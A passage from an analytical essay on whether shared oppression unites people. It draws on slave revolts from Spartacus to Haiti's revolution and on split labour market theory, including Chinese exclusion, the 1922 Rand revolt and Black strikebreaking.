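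The fans had not been assigned to towns at random, and those who chose a beach resort with a busy nightlife may have been more likely to cause trouble. Two of the researchers had also advised the city police on their approach.

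## Revolts among enslaved people of many origins

The England fans in Portugal at least spoke one language. Slave owners have long believed that a common language makes people harder to control. In *Laws*, Plato has his main speaker cite the frequent revolts of the Messenians, a Greek people whom Sparta had conquered and put to work on the land. To prevent revolts, the speaker recommends that masters own slaves from different countries who, if possible, speak different languages, and that they treat their slaves well.

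Aristotle's *Politics* similarly recommends that farm slaves come from several peoples. Harland (2024) explains in *Europeans, Asians, and Greeks* that Aristotle placed all non-Greeks low in a natural hierarchy, alongside slaves and animals. Yet he thought a master should pay attention to the differences among them.

Suppose an owner has 100 slaves, each of whom speaks only the language of their own people. If they come in equal numbers from two peoples, each can talk to 49 of the others. If they come in equal numbers from ten, each can talk to only 9. Mixing peoples loses some of its effect once they have all learned their owner's language.

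If shared bondage were enough to unite people, mixing their origins would make an owner no safer. The owners may have been wrong to think that mixing protected them, and in practice they often bought whomever the traders had for sale. But if they were right, rebels should mostly be people who could talk to each other, and mixed rebellions should tend to split by origin.

### The armies that left Spartacus

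In 73 BC a group of gladiators, mostly Gauls and Thracians, planned to escape from their school at Capua. Plutarch writes that two hundred were in the plot and that seventy-eight got away after someone betrayed it. Their best-known leader was Spartacus, a Thracian. Orosius, a fifth-century Christian historian, calls the other two leaders, Crixus and Oenomaus, Gauls.

The rebellion soon spread beyond the gladiators. The summary of Livy's Book 95 mentions slaves and workhouse prisoners. Appian adds free farmhands, and says the army grew quickly because Spartacus divided the plunder equally. Bondage cannot explain why free men joined. Equal division also eased the collective action problem, because people had to join to get a share.

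This mixed army defeated several Roman forces. But it divided at least twice, and the Romans destroyed each part that left:

| Account | First group to leave | Second group to leave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plutarch | "German contingent", destroyed after marching off out of overconfidence | left after a disagreement; 12,300 killed |
| Appian | Crixus's force, two thirds killed; no reason given for leaving | 10,000 in a separate camp, two thirds killed; no reason given |
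| Livy's summaries | Crixus and 20,000 men | 35,000 killed, mainly Gauls and Germans, with their leaders Castus and Gannicus |

Some of the numbers are clearly unreliable. One translation of Appian gives Crixus 3,000 men, while the Perseus text gives him 30,000. Appian probably wrote the larger figure, because he says two thirds of Crixus's men died, and Livy's summary puts the dead at 20,000.

The earliest account is by Sallust, who wrote about thirty years after the war. In a fragment of his *Histories*, the rebels have run out of food and a Roman force is camped nearby. Crixus and his fellow Gauls and Germans want to attack, Spartacus argues against it, and the two sides almost come to blows. They disagreed about strategy, but they divided by origin. Crixus died the following year, so this quarrel may not be the reason he left.

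Ridley (1944), in *Spartacus*, described two apparently antagonistic camps, with the Germans and Gauls in one and the Thracians and everyone else in the other. There is little ancient evidence that the two camps hated each other. After Crixus died, Spartacus sacrificed 300 Roman prisoners in his honour. When the Roman general Crassus later drove a second group that had left Spartacus from its camp beside a lake, Spartacus came to its aid in time to stop the rout.

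The Gauls also did not behave as a simple ethnic explanation would predict. According to Plutarch, Spartacus wanted to cross the Alps so that his followers could go home to Gaul and Thrace. Crossing would have brought the Gauls almost home but left the Thracians with a long way to go. Yet the men refused and went on plundering Italy, and the Gauls and Germans were the ones who broke away.

Food supply may explain more of the second split. Crassus had trapped the army in the toe of Italy with a ditch and wall nearly sixty kilometres long. Spartacus got a third of his men across on a snowy night, and in Plutarch's account the disagreement came soon afterward. But Appian puts the defeat of the 10,000 before the siege. If he means the same group, hunger behind the wall can't have driven it away. Large armies living off the land may also separate simply because they find more food that way.

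On this evidence, origin explains who left with whom better than why they left. Even this conclusion is uncertain, because every account comes from a Greek or Roman writer rather than a rebel. Plutarch and Appian wrote about two centuries after the war. Sallust thought the rebels had "the savagery of barbarians and the temperament of slaves", so he was unlikely to look for a sensible reason for them to separate.

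### Two slave armies in Sicily

Before Crassus trapped him, Spartacus had hoped to land 2,000 men in Sicily and restart the slave wars there. The first of those wars, from about 135 to 132 BC, began as two separate revolts. Eunus, a Syrian with a reputation as a prophet, led the one at Enna, and Cleon, a herdsman from Cilicia in southern Anatolia, led the other in the southwest of the island.

The Greek historian Diodorus of Sicily, who gives the fullest account, wrote that people expected the two bands to destroy each other. Instead, Cleon accepted Eunus as king and served as his general.

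Eunus and Cleon had more in common than a Gaul and a Thracian did. Both came from the eastern Mediterranean, where many people spoke Greek and were used to kings who claimed divine favour. Eunus took the name Antiochus, which several Syrian kings had used. Cleon could therefore submit to him as a king, which was a familiar arrangement, and they did not have to invent a form of joint command during a war. We can't tell from Diodorus's account whether their followers felt like one people.

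### Berbice, 1763

The Dutch colony of Berbice, in what is now Guyana, had close to 5,000 enslaved people of African descent, 300 enslaved Amerindians and 350 Europeans. The rebellion that began there on 27 February 1763 lasted more than a year, long enough to show whether the rebels stayed united. *Dodging Rebellion* (Kars, 2016) uses Dutch records of the questioning of almost 900 people.

The revolt quickly involved almost the whole enslaved population, and most of the Europeans fled. This breadth seems to fit the claim that shared oppression unites divided groups, but Kars found that people had organised first on their own plantations and then across plantations through "nations", communities of people who came from the same broad region of Africa and shared a language.

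The leading nation was the Amina, speakers of Akan and Ga from the Gold Coast in what is now Ghana. Kars notes that these people would not have regarded themselves as one group in Africa. Their pan-ethnic identity formed in the Americas, after the slave trade had forced them together. Bondage thus helped create a wider community, but only among people who could understand each other. Many Amina officers probably also had military experience from Africa.

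In *More Than a Fearful Refusal To Participate*, an excerpt from her book on the rebellion, Kars describes the reasons others had to be wary of the Amina. The least willing to join seem to have been the people on the sugar plantations of the company that owned the colony. Many had been born there and had children, elderly relatives and gardens to protect. The rebel leaders wanted those plantations to keep producing sugar and rum.

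When the rebels took West Souburg, a company plantation with just over a hundred workers, they led the Amina away and beheaded the driver, who had opposed them. Most of the others had to keep cutting cane. At another plantation, the rebel governor, Coffij, reportedly told people who had tried to help their manager that they must now be slaves to the others.

Many people hid from both sides. On the Boschlust plantation, the eighteen enslaved workers urged their owner to flee before the rebels killed him, but declined to flee with him. Four escorted him to the next colony, where they left him and took the luggage back. Another man told Dutch investigators that "he did not want to be anyone's slave, and so he stayed home."

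These people differed from the free riders in the village tax example, who would all gain if the refusal succeeded. A cane worker at West Souburg did not expect to gain from a rebel victory. As Kars told UMBC, her university, "neither side was offering a life free from slavery". The enslaved people of Berbice had all suffered under the same system, but only some of them would have benefited if the rebels had won.

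Prisoners had a reason to claim they had stayed out of the rebellion, since the Dutch executed 128 people. But some evidence is harder to dismiss. Amerindian spies repeatedly reported during the rebellion that people on the company plantations wanted nothing to do with the rebels. Several women, without naming anyone, also said that rebels had killed their children. They had little to gain by saying so, because the Dutch weren't interested in what enslaved people had done to each other.

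The rebels' unity broke down as the danger increased. Coffij proposed dividing the colony in half with the Dutch, but many of his officers and soldiers preferred to fight. They replaced him with Atta, an Amina who had arrived from Africa more recently, and Coffij shot himself. Dutch reinforcements began to arrive in November 1763. By early 1764 the rebels were hungry and sick, and the Amina and two other African nations, the Kanga and the Louango, were fighting one another as much as they were fighting the Dutch.

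The rebels stayed divided even though their common enemy was winning. Hunger presumably made the split worse, as the experiments on scarcity would suggest. The split also resembles the quarrel in Sallust, because the rebels disagreed about what to do and then divided largely by origin.

The Dutch had also secured allies by treating some groups better than others. Their treaties protected "friendly" Amerindians from enslavement and bound some of them to help put down revolts. Carib and Arawak fighters kept the rebels from settling inland, where they might have grown food and held out for years. By fighting for the ruler, these groups did more than the favoured group in Weingast's game, which only stands aside.

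### Jamaica and Bahia

Tacky's Revolt in Jamaica, named after one of its leaders, was a series of conspiracies and uprisings in 1760 and 1761. Kars puts the number involved at well over a thousand. The core group was the people whom the English called Coromantees and the Dutch called Amina. The historian Vincent Brown argued in *Tacky's Revolt* (2020) that the rebellion was partly an extension of West African wars, in which some of the rebels had learned to fight. The rebels also relied on obeah, a spiritual practice whose specialists offered protection and healing.

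Kars writes that the Coromantees intended to create a West African state with themselves on top. Enslaved people of other origins had less to gain from such a state, and some could expect to serve in it. Historians disagree even about how united the Coromantees were. Kars cites Maria Alessandra Bollettino, who argued that historians have been wrong to treat the uprisings as a single event. If she is right, the uprisings are weaker evidence of coordination across the island.

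Maroons, who lived in free communities founded by escaped slaves, were among the rebels' most effective opponents, and a Maroon marksman killed Tacky. Treaties of 1739 and 1740 had recognised the Maroons' freedom and required them to help suppress revolts. Many Maroons also had Gold Coast ancestors, but this common origin did not produce solidarity with the rebels once the British had given the Maroons better terms.

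Several hundred Africans revolted in Salvador, the capital of Bahia in Brazil, on the night of 24 January 1835. João José Reis's *Slave Rebellion in Brazil* (1993) is the standard account. The leaders were Muslims, known locally as Malês, and most of the rebels were Nagôs, or Yoruba speakers. Muslim teachers had been holding meetings where people prayed and learned to read Arabic. The meetings gave the conspirators a reason to gather and a network of people who trusted each other. Many of the rebels wore amulets containing passages from the Qur'an.

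Some freed Africans joined the revolt, while Black people born in Brazil stayed out, even those who were still enslaved. Being enslaved therefore predicts participation rather poorly, and African birth, language and religion predict it better. Language and religion are hard to separate, because non-Muslim Nagôs also joined, while many Africans from other nations did not.

The revolt lasted about three hours, which makes its unity difficult to judge. Kars similarly argues that records of conspiracies the authorities discovered in time tend to emphasise unity, because nobody had to carry out the plan. The Berbice rebels would also have seemed united if the Dutch had ended the rebellion on the first night. Shorter revolts are therefore likely to look more united than longer ones, whatever the rebels thought of each other.

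### Revolts on slave ships

The crew of a slave ship treated captives of all origins almost uniformly. It kept them in the same hold for the same purpose, although it usually separated men and women. In *Why didn't slaves revolt more often during the Middle Passage?*, Marcum and Skarbek (2014) asked why so many voyages passed without a revolt.

The lack of revolts had partly physical causes. PsyPost's *the collective action problem helps explain lack of revolts* notes that the captives often outnumbered the crew but were chained and unarmed. Marcum and Skarbek argued that the collective action problem was another important obstacle, and an unusually severe one, because some captives nearly always died in a revolt and crews tortured and killed conspirators.

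From this they predicted that revolt would be easier with fewer captives, with fewer men among them, and with captives of more similar origin. They tested the argument on voyages from 1750 to 1775. The first prediction makes sense because a small group is easier to organise, and each person in it matters more. The second is surprising if revolt depends on strength. One possible reason for it is that crews often left women unchained, which let them move around the ship and pass on information.

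The third applies the masters' theory again, this time to people who had only just met and had little chance to learn a common language. Its evidence is the most open to other explanations. *Resisting Slavery*, a Wilson Quarterly report on David Richardson's research, notes that captives from Senegambia, the region around the Senegal and Gambia rivers, were especially likely to fight back. If ships from one region carried people of more similar origin, their revolts might reflect a shared language or something else about the region, such as recent wars. Comparing ships from the same port whose captives were more or less mixed in origin would help separate these explanations.

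Revolts rarely succeeded, but traders took them seriously enough to double their crews. Richardson estimates that the extra cost kept about a million Africans from being shipped across the Atlantic. Most of the benefit of a revolt therefore went to people the rebels never met, and a captive who thought only of his own chances would have given that benefit no weight.

### What common bondage lacked

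Genovese, in *From Rebellion to Revolution*, agreed with the historian Herbert Aptheker that the "cause" of slave revolt was slavery. This is hard to dispute as an account of motive. But people were also enslaved on the voyages without a revolt and on the plantations where people hid from the rebels, so slavery can't explain why some people acted together and others didn't.

The people who did act together usually had some way to talk and some reason to trust each other before the fighting began, through a gladiators' barracks, an Amina nation or a prayer meeting. They also needed leaders whose authority they all accepted. Cleon recognised Eunus as his king, but Crixus and Atta each had their own followers, who had different aims for the war.

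Those advantages were enough to start a revolt, but to keep one together for a year or more, the rebels also had to agree on what to do with their freedom. Spartacus's men could not agree whether to leave Italy. In Berbice, some people wanted an African state that exported sugar, while others wanted to be left alone to tend their gardens. The Dutch had given them no reason to settle that question before they revolted.

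## Free people of colour and the enslaved in Saint-Domingue

Nearly the whole population of Berbice was enslaved. The French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, also depended on slavery, but tens of thousands of its people of African descent were free, and some owned slaves. Between 1789 and 1804 the French changed their treatment of this free group several times, and each time its relations with the enslaved changed too. The slave revolt that began in the colony in 1791 was the largest in history and the only one to succeed, as Dubois (2004) writes in *Avengers of the New World*.

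### A class between masters and slaves

The law classed a free person with any African ancestry as a free person of colour. This included Black people as well as people of mixed descent, so Dubois avoids the common term "mulatto". The table shows the population just before the revolution. The figures come from parish data by the colonial lawyer Moreau de Saint-Méry, which Robert Stein (1981) used in *The Free Men of Colour and the Revolution in Saint Domingue, 1789-1792*.

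| Province | Enslaved | Free people of colour | Whites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North | 140,166 | 6,637 | 11,176 |
| West | 180,452 | 10,952 | 13,764 |
| South | 104,528 | 5,835 | 8,713 |
| Total | 425,146 | 23,424 | 33,653 |

The JCB Library's *The Other Revolution*, a digital catalogue of documents from the period, gives a different count of about 30,000 people in each free group and at least 465,000 enslaved people. By either count, nearly nine people in ten were enslaved.

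Some free people of colour were rich. Julien Raimond, an indigo planter who became their main spokesman in Paris, claimed that free people of colour owned more than half the colony's land and a third of its slaves. Robert Stein thinks he was probably exaggerating. Garrigus (2015), in *Vincent Ogé Jeune (1757-91)*, counts only 100 to 200 wealthy planters and merchants among roughly 25,000 free people of colour. But men with no plantation also helped to maintain slavery by serving in the militia and in the rural police that hunted runaways. Some of the policemen were slaves earning their freedom by catching other slaves.

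The Code Noir, the French slave law of 1685, gave freed people the same rights as people born free. After the Seven Years' War ended in 1763, officials began to take those rights away. They barred people of African descent from practising medicine or law, from using the names of their white relatives, and eventually from dressing like whites. Raimond's mother had married a Frenchman in 1726 without anyone recording her race, but in the 1760s notaries began to call her a mulatto. *Redrawing the Color Line*, another article by Garrigus, argues that the class of free people of colour was so large partly because of these new racial definitions.

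White colonists disagreed about whether the policy was wise. In 1771, administrators argued that slaves had to see that freedom would not make them their masters' equals, so that they would believe their colour condemned them to servitude. The marquis de Rouvray, a planter and army officer, compared the colony to a besieged city and wanted free people of colour as allies. Both sides meant to protect slavery. Rouvray recommended roughly the strategy of the ruler in Weingast's game, who gives one group a reason to stand aside while he exploits the other. Most planters preferred to keep free people of colour below them, even though this gave that group a grievance against the planters.

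That grievance did not make free people of colour natural allies of the enslaved. A free man of colour could improve his position by winning equality with whites, and he could lose much of what he owned if slavery ended.

### Rights for free men only

The French Revolution began in 1789 with a declaration that all men were free and equal in rights. Free men of colour asked the National Assembly in Paris to apply it to them, but in March 1790 the Assembly let the colonists run their internal affairs.

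That October, Vincent Ogé, who had been lobbying alongside Raimond in Paris, returned to Saint-Domingue and raised several hundred men to demand the vote. He had earlier proposed gradual abolition to a group of planters in Paris, but he did not recruit slaves for his revolt and wrote that he was not against slavery. His fellow leader Jean-Baptiste Chavannes seems to have been more willing to seek slaves' help. White troops defeated them within weeks, and in February 1791 the authorities executed both men by breaking them on the wheel.

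Garrigus finds Ogé's revolt puzzling because rich free men of colour were politically conservative and had a lot to lose. The JCB Library describes Ogé as a small and unsuccessful merchant, which would make the revolt less surprising. Either way, he risked his life for equality among free men.

Others also chose to fight without the enslaved. In January 1791 several hundred plantation slaves in the south offered to support free men of colour who had taken up arms. The slaves wanted three free days a week, which they believed the king had already granted. The free men promised to pass on the demand but refused to fight alongside them.

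Ogé's death embarrassed the National Assembly, and in May the Assembly gave political rights to men of colour born to two free parents. White colonists refused to obey. In September, before news of the slave revolt reached Paris, the Assembly gave in and let the colonists decide the matter.

The slaves of the northern plain had risen in August. Their leaders later claimed to have 100,000 people in arms. Some of Ogé's former followers joined the revolt, but some free men of colour in Le Cap, the main northern port, formed a unit to fight it. Gros, a white prisoner of the rebels, reported that many people of mixed descent in their camps had stayed under duress. He may have believed them too easily, since they had good reason to say so to a white man who might later testify about them.

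The rebels were also divided. In late 1791 their leaders, Jean-François and Georges Biassou, offered to send most of their followers back to the plantations in return for an amnesty and freedom for several hundred people. Many of the followers were furious. When a delegation took white prisoners to Le Cap as part of the negotiations, a crowd with swords stopped it on the road and threatened to send only the prisoners' heads.

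The colonial assembly refused the offer because it would not bargain with slaves. Rouvray failed to persuade the assembly to grant rights to free men of colour in return for their help against the revolt. The planters could have tried to win over the free men of colour or the rebel leaders with concessions, but for the moment they did neither.

### The "Swiss"

In the Western Province, free men of colour were better organised and soon at war with the whites of Port-au-Prince. They needed soldiers, so they recruited several hundred rebel slaves and promised them freedom. People called these recruits the Swiss, after the Swiss mercenaries who served the French king.

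The alliance worked well at first. In early September 1791 it drove a force from Port-au-Prince into the cane fields and set the fields on fire. Frightened whites then signed a series of agreements that accepted the free men's political demands but did not mention the Swiss.

The free men argued about what to do with the Swiss. Many wanted to free them but make them serve eight years in the rural police. White radicals in Port-au-Prince objected that this would reward rebellion. André Rigaud, a goldsmith who had studied in Bordeaux, was among those who defended the Swiss, but the more conservative leaders agreed to deport them. The ship's captain tried to sell them in Belize and then abandoned them on the coast of Jamaica. The British sent them back to Saint-Domingue, where sixty were executed and most of the others died of hunger and disease on a prison ship.

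Geggus devotes a chapter of *Haitian Revolutionary Studies* to the Swiss and the problem of cooperation between slaves and free people of colour. The two groups had fought together and won, but there was very little solidarity between them. Most of the free leaders would not risk their new agreement with the whites to protect their enslaved allies. Simmel thought that a society arranged in ranks would resist a despot better than an unorganised society of equals. In Saint-Domingue, the middle rank was organised enough to resist, but its members used their strength to bargain for themselves.

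They gained little from it. In November a white crowd in Port-au-Prince lynched a Black soldier from the free men's army. Fighting followed, the city burned, and the agreement collapsed. Both sides then armed more slaves, again promising freedom to those who fought.

In April 1792 France gave free men of colour full political equality with whites. It presented the decree as a response to the slave revolt, and supporters argued that the two free groups together could save the colony. That June several prominent free men of colour from the town of Saint-Marc called for uniting with whites to return the slaves to the plantations. According to the JCB Library, fighting between whites and free people of colour continued, but the slave revolt had greatly increased hostility between free people of colour and slaves.

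We would expect this if graded treatment divides people. But the revolt had also threatened the free men's property, so some of them might have turned against the slaves even without the new law.

### Emancipation and civil war

Two French officials, Léger-Félicité Sonthonax and Étienne Polverel, arrived in September 1792 to enforce the new law. When the colony's governor led a revolt against them in Le Cap in June 1793, they offered freedom to rebel slaves who would fight on their side. On 29 August Sonthonax freed all slaves in the Northern Province, and in 1794 the National Convention extended emancipation to all French colonies. The historian Jeremy Popkin argued in *You Are All Free* (2010) that the crisis in Le Cap was crucial to emancipation, which nothing earlier in the revolution had made certain.

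France was also at war with Spain and Britain, and both invaded the colony. The British promised to protect the interests of free people of colour, and some planters of colour accepted their rule. Slavery continued under the British. Toussaint Louverture, a former slave who had been one of Biassou's officers, fought for Spain until he joined the French in 1794. By 1799 he controlled most of the colony for France, while Rigaud controlled much of the south.

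Everyone in French territory was now legally free, but this did not unite the armies of Louverture and Rigaud. War broke out between them in June 1799 and lasted until Rigaud fled in the summer of 1800. Louverture had about 45,000 soldiers and Rigaud about 15,000. The American navy also blockaded Rigaud's ports to protect its trade with Louverture.

Louverture presented the war as a matter of colour. In a church in Port-au-Prince, he reminded free people of colour that they had sacrificed the Swiss, and said they had done it because the Swiss were Black. He added that Rigaud refused to obey him for the same reason. But Rigaud had been one of the men who spoke up for the Swiss. Rigaud replied that his mother was Black and that he had always obeyed his Black brother.

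Both armies also included former slaves and free people of colour. Several officers who had been slaves fought for Rigaud, as did Lamour Desrances (also spelled Dérance), an African-born leader in the mountains near Port-au-Prince. Many free people of colour fought for Louverture. Dubois concludes that the war was about territory and power, noting that Rigaud and Louverture both made former slaves stay on the plantations and wanted trade with Britain and the United States. Rigaud rang the alarm bells at Les Cayes to summon plantation workers to his defence, but none came.

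The war is weaker evidence against the claim than it first appears, because the two groups no longer faced a strong common oppressor. France had too few troops to rule the colony directly. A letter from General Hédouville, a former French agent, had also allowed Rigaud to claim he was France's legitimate representative. Simmel expected factions to multiply when a monarch lost power, and French authority in Saint-Domingue had nearly disappeared.

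Louverture's victory left a large gap between officers and labourers. In October 1800 he put plantation work under military discipline, with fines or imprisonment for people who left without permission. A year later workers in the north revolted, in a dispute where nearly everyone on both sides was Black. Louverture had his adopted nephew, General Moïse, shot for supporting the workers.

### How the French united their opponents

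Napoleon Bonaparte sent his brother-in-law, General Charles Leclerc, to retake control early in 1802. Rigaud and his former officer Alexandre Pétion sailed with the expedition. Louverture's army fought hard for about three months, but then its generals surrendered and Leclerc gave many of them commands. He deported Rigaud in the spring and Louverture in June.

By that summer Leclerc had divided his opponents fairly well. Pétion, Henri Christophe and Jean-Jacques Dessalines, the last two formerly Louverture's generals, were hunting rebels for France. They had kept their rank, while the plantation workers were losing their weapons.

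Then word came that General Antoine Richepance was restoring slavery in Guadeloupe, another French island that had freed its slaves. Dubois dates the re-enslavement of most people there to 1803, but Richepance had made clear in July 1802 where policy was heading. He also reserved the title of French citizen for whites. Plantation workers in Saint-Domingue could expect to become slaves again, and men like Pétion to lose the equality they had won in 1792. The losses would not be equal, but both groups now had much to lose from a French victory.

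Plantation workers acted on the news first, and their revolt spread through the summer. The officers stayed with the French until October. By then the French were executing Black and mixed-descent soldiers whom they suspected of disloyalty, sometimes on slight evidence. On 7 October Leclerc wrote to Bonaparte that no man of colour who had ever worn an epaulette should be left in the colony.

The officers could see who was being killed, though they could not have read that letter. Pétion and Augustin Clervaux, another officer of mixed descent, changed sides about a week later. Christophe and Dessalines joined them before the end of the month. The French responded by drowning hundreds of colonial soldiers still in their own ranks at Le Cap.

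Earlier French policies had separated officers from workers and free-born people from former slaves. These killings threatened officers of colour whatever their background and however well they had served, so obedience protected them less and less.

Yellow fever makes this harder to interpret. By October it had killed most of Leclerc's soldiers, which also made a revolt far more likely to succeed. Philippe Girard's *The Slaves Who Defeated Napoleon* (2011) emphasises ambition and self-interest on all sides, and an ambitious officer had good reason to leave a dying army. In Weingast's game, French policy increased what the officers would lose by submitting, while the fever increased their chance of winning. Both happened within a few months, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

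Leclerc died of the fever in November, and General Rochambeau replaced him. According to *Napoleon's Americans*, people of mixed descent had sympathised with French rule until Rochambeau's repression drove them to the rebels. This does not explain why Pétion had already left, but it suggests that brutality turned civilians as well as officers against the French. The civilians may also have been influenced by the fact that the French were losing by then.

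The combined army forced out the last large French garrison in November 1803. On 1 January 1804 its generals declared independence. Former slaves signed the declaration beside former slave owners, several of whom had fought against Dessalines in the war of 1799. Dessalines, a former slave, became head of the new state.

### The rebels who never surrendered

Some rebels had kept fighting while Christophe and Dessalines served Leclerc. One was Jean-Baptiste Sans Souci, who was probably born in the Kongo region of Africa. In *Silencing the Past* (1995), the anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot told the story of Sans Souci's conflict with the generals, which he called a "war within the war".

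When the generals changed sides in October 1802, they expected to take command. Sans Souci refused to serve under Christophe, who had been hunting him a few weeks earlier. Christophe invited him to a meeting in 1803 and had his men kill him. Christophe later built a palace nearby and named it Sans-Souci, though historians disagree about whether he named it after the dead man.

Dessalines's side also captured Lamour Desrances, who had rejected its authority, and Desrances died in prison. Both victims were African-born, while most of the generals were Creoles (born in the colony) who spoke its language fluently and had held rank under Louverture. Many of the African-born fighters led independent bands in the mountains and had little interest in returning to a plantation under another general.

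This division is easy to exaggerate. In *Debating the Haitian Revolution and Kongomania*, Childs describes Geggus's complaint that historians have overlooked the many Creole slaves who fought in the revolution. If Geggus is right, Creoles were among the ordinary fighters as well as the generals, and birthplace alone is a poor guide to what people wanted.

The killing of Sans Souci also shows that a united army is weaker evidence of solidarity than it seems. He and Christophe faced the same threat from the French and both wanted to defeat them, but they could not agree on who should be in charge, so Christophe had him killed.

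### Colour, class, region and rivalry

Dessalines tried to abolish the old distinctions by law. Under his 1805 constitution, Haitians of every colour were to be known only as Blacks. This included some Germans and some Polish soldiers who had come with the French army and stayed. Other whites could not own land, and Dessalines had ordered the killing of most of the remaining French in 1804.

The law could not settle who would get the plantations the French had left behind. Many people of mixed descent claimed their white fathers' estates. Dessalines investigated their titles and took land from those whose claims he rejected. In October 1806 officers from the west and south rebelled and killed him near Port-au-Prince. Christophe then ruled the north, eventually as king, while Pétion became president of a republic in the west and south.

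Colour explains a lot about the divisions before 1792, when the law used ancestry to decide who could vote. It also looks like the obvious explanation for the later split between a Black king in the north and a president of mixed descent in the south. It is less useful for explaining Christophe's killing of Sans Souci or Louverture's execution of Moïse. Class explains Moïse's execution better, because he had sided with plantation workers against Louverture's labour policy. But class explains little about the war between Louverture and Rigaud, whose economic policies were very similar.

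Region mattered from the beginning, even though the laws on free people of colour were the same throughout the colony. Robert Stein finds that free men of colour on the northern plain never fought the whites again after Ogé's defeat, while those in the west and south became more united and more violent. Those in the main sugar districts of the north were only 35 percent of the free population there, so they had less chance of winning on their own, and they lived closest to the slave revolt. Mountains separated the three provinces, and the south had developed its own trade with Jamaica and its own leaders.

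In 1810 Rigaud returned from France and took control of the south from Pétion. Both men were of mixed descent, came from the same class, and had fought on the same side in 1799, so their split owed more to region and personal rivalry than to colour or class. Rigaud died the next year, and the south rejoined Pétion's republic in 1812. The north remained separate until Christophe's death in 1820.

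## Why exploited workers divided by wage and race

In Saint-Domingue, the law separated free people of colour from the enslaved. Differences in pay can similarly divide wage workers, even if nobody in power intends it.

The sociologist Edna Bonacich, in *A Theory of Ethnic Antagonism* (1972), traced much of the hostility between ethnic groups to a "split labour market", in which employers can hire two groups for the same work at very different prices. She argued that the difference comes from the workers' resources and motives rather than race itself. For example, a migrant who plans to save for two years and go home may accept a wage that a settled worker with children would refuse. Brown (2025), in *Split labor market theory*, notes that the price also depends on recruitment, training and how likely the workers are to join a union, so one group can be cheaper even at the same wage.

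This creates a conflict among three parties. Employers want the cheapest labour they can get. Lower-paid workers want jobs that pay better than their alternatives. Higher-paid workers want to stop employers from replacing them. They can do this at the lower-paid workers' expense by pressing for exclusion, which keeps the other group out of the country or the trade, or for a caste system, which confines it to the worse jobs. Bonacich considered both victories for the higher-paid workers because both prevent undercutting. Higher-paid workers can also try to raise everyone to the same pay.

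### When equal pay is the better bargain

A hypothetical cannery has 100 jobs. The town has 100 more expensive workers, who expect 10 coins a day, and 50 cheaper workers, who accept 6. All are equally good at the job, and there is no other work. The table shows average daily earnings in each group, counting the unemployed as earning nothing.

| Rule | Dearer workers | Cheaper workers | Owner's wage bill |
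| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, so the owner hires the cheaper workers first | 5.0 | 6.0 | 800 |
| Exclusion of the cheaper workers | 10.0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Caste: cheaper workers get only the 20 worst jobs | 8.0 | 2.4 | 920 |
| 10 coins for everyone, with hiring by lot | 6.7 | 6.7 | 1,000 |

Exclusion is best for the higher-paid workers if it works. If it fails, perhaps because the owner brings in the excluded workers to break a strike, they are back in the first row. If exclusion succeeds with probability q, it gives them 5 + 5q coins on average, so equal pay is better when q is below one third. If a joint union could also win a raise to 12 coins, equal pay would give them 8 on average, and exclusion would be better only if its chance of success were above 60 percent.

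Equal pay also becomes more attractive as the cheaper group grows. With 100 cheaper workers instead of 50, the more expensive workers would earn nothing without a rule and an average of 5 coins with equal pay set at 10. Exclusion would then be the better bet only if its chance of success were above 50%.

The lower-paid workers need fair hiring as well as fair pay. An owner who prefers the higher-paid group and must pay everyone 10 will hire that group's 100 members first, leaving the others without work. The economist W. H. Hutt argued in *The Economics of the Colour Bar* (1964) that demands for equal pay had this effect in South Africa.

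### Whether employers create the division

The economist Michael Reich held employers more responsible. He argued that employers have a reason to encourage racism because it weakens workers' bargaining power. Similarly, in John Roemer's 1979 model of divide and conquer, an employer can weaken workers' unity by mixing Black and white workers, because of how they feel about each other. Both groups then earn less than they would without the dissension, the employer earns more, and market forces don't remove the discrimination.

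The two theories disagree about whether discrimination benefits higher-paid workers. Reich compared American metropolitan areas and found greater income inequality among whites where the gap between Black and white incomes was wider. We would expect this if racism hurts most white workers too, but differences in the areas' industries and labour laws could also explain it.

Mason (1992), in *The divide-and-conquer and employer/employee models of discrimination*, argues that Reich's model is analytically identical to Kenneth Arrow's model of employers who discriminate. If so, wage data may be unable to distinguish a strategy of dividing workers from an employer's own prejudice. Evidence of who demanded a colour bar, who paid for it and who tried to remove it is more informative.

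### Chinese exclusion and the Rand revolt

By that test, the campaign against Chinese immigration fits Bonacich's theory well. The Workingmen's Party of California, led by the Irish immigrant Denis Kearney, demanded exclusion in the late 1870s, while railways and other large employers of Chinese labour had an interest in continued immigration. Brown cites Terry Boswell's argument that exclusion came about because white workers felt threatened by Chinese immigration and mobilised against it. Even the Knights of Labor, a national union that admitted Black workers, supported exclusion.

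In South Africa, white workers fought to preserve a caste system. Gold prices were falling in 1921, and mining companies on the Witwatersrand planned to replace about 2,000 white miners in semi-skilled jobs with Black miners, who earned less than a tenth as much. White miners went on strike in January 1922. In March the strike became an armed revolt in which some strikers killed Black miners and residents. The government put down the revolt with artillery and aircraft, and about 200 people died.

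White workers wanted to keep the colour bar that the companies wanted to weaken, which is hard to explain if employers maintained the division. The strikers lost, but two years later white voters elected a coalition that included the Labour Party, and a 1926 law reserved skilled mining jobs for whites and people of mixed descent.

Choy (2024), in *A theory of discriminatory institutions*, suggests why dominant workers might choose a caste system over exclusion. They benefit when oppressed workers do tasks that complement their own, but lose when both groups compete for resources such as land. A white mine supervisor needed a Black crew to supervise, so he would have lost his job if Black miners had been expelled. A white labourer in California gained less from a Chinese labourer doing the same work.

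### Strikebreaking and the 1919 steel strike

Unions that excluded Black workers could also create the strikebreakers they feared. Whatley (1993), in *African-American Strikebreaking from the Civil War to the New Deal*, counted 141 strikes between 1847 and 1929 in which employers used Black strikebreakers, only 12 of them south of Virginia. Real farm wages in the South were 40 to 50 percent below northern ones, so a northern employer could offer a southern worker a raise and still pay less than the union wage.

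For many Black workers, breaking a strike was also the only way into a trade. The Sons of Vulcan, an ironworkers' union, excluded them, and in 1875 Black strikebreakers from Richmond, Virginia, defeated its strike in Pittsburgh. In 1881 the reorganised union voted to admit Black workers and set out to recruit Richmond's ironworkers so that employers could not use them as strikebreakers again. Its members had apparently come to doubt that exclusion would work.

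Other unions were slower to learn this. The American Railway Union's constitution excluded Black workers, and when the union struck in 1894, Black strikebreakers formed an "Anti-Railway Union". Some recruits elsewhere had answered advertisements that didn't mention a strike, but Whatley thinks most knew they were breaking one.

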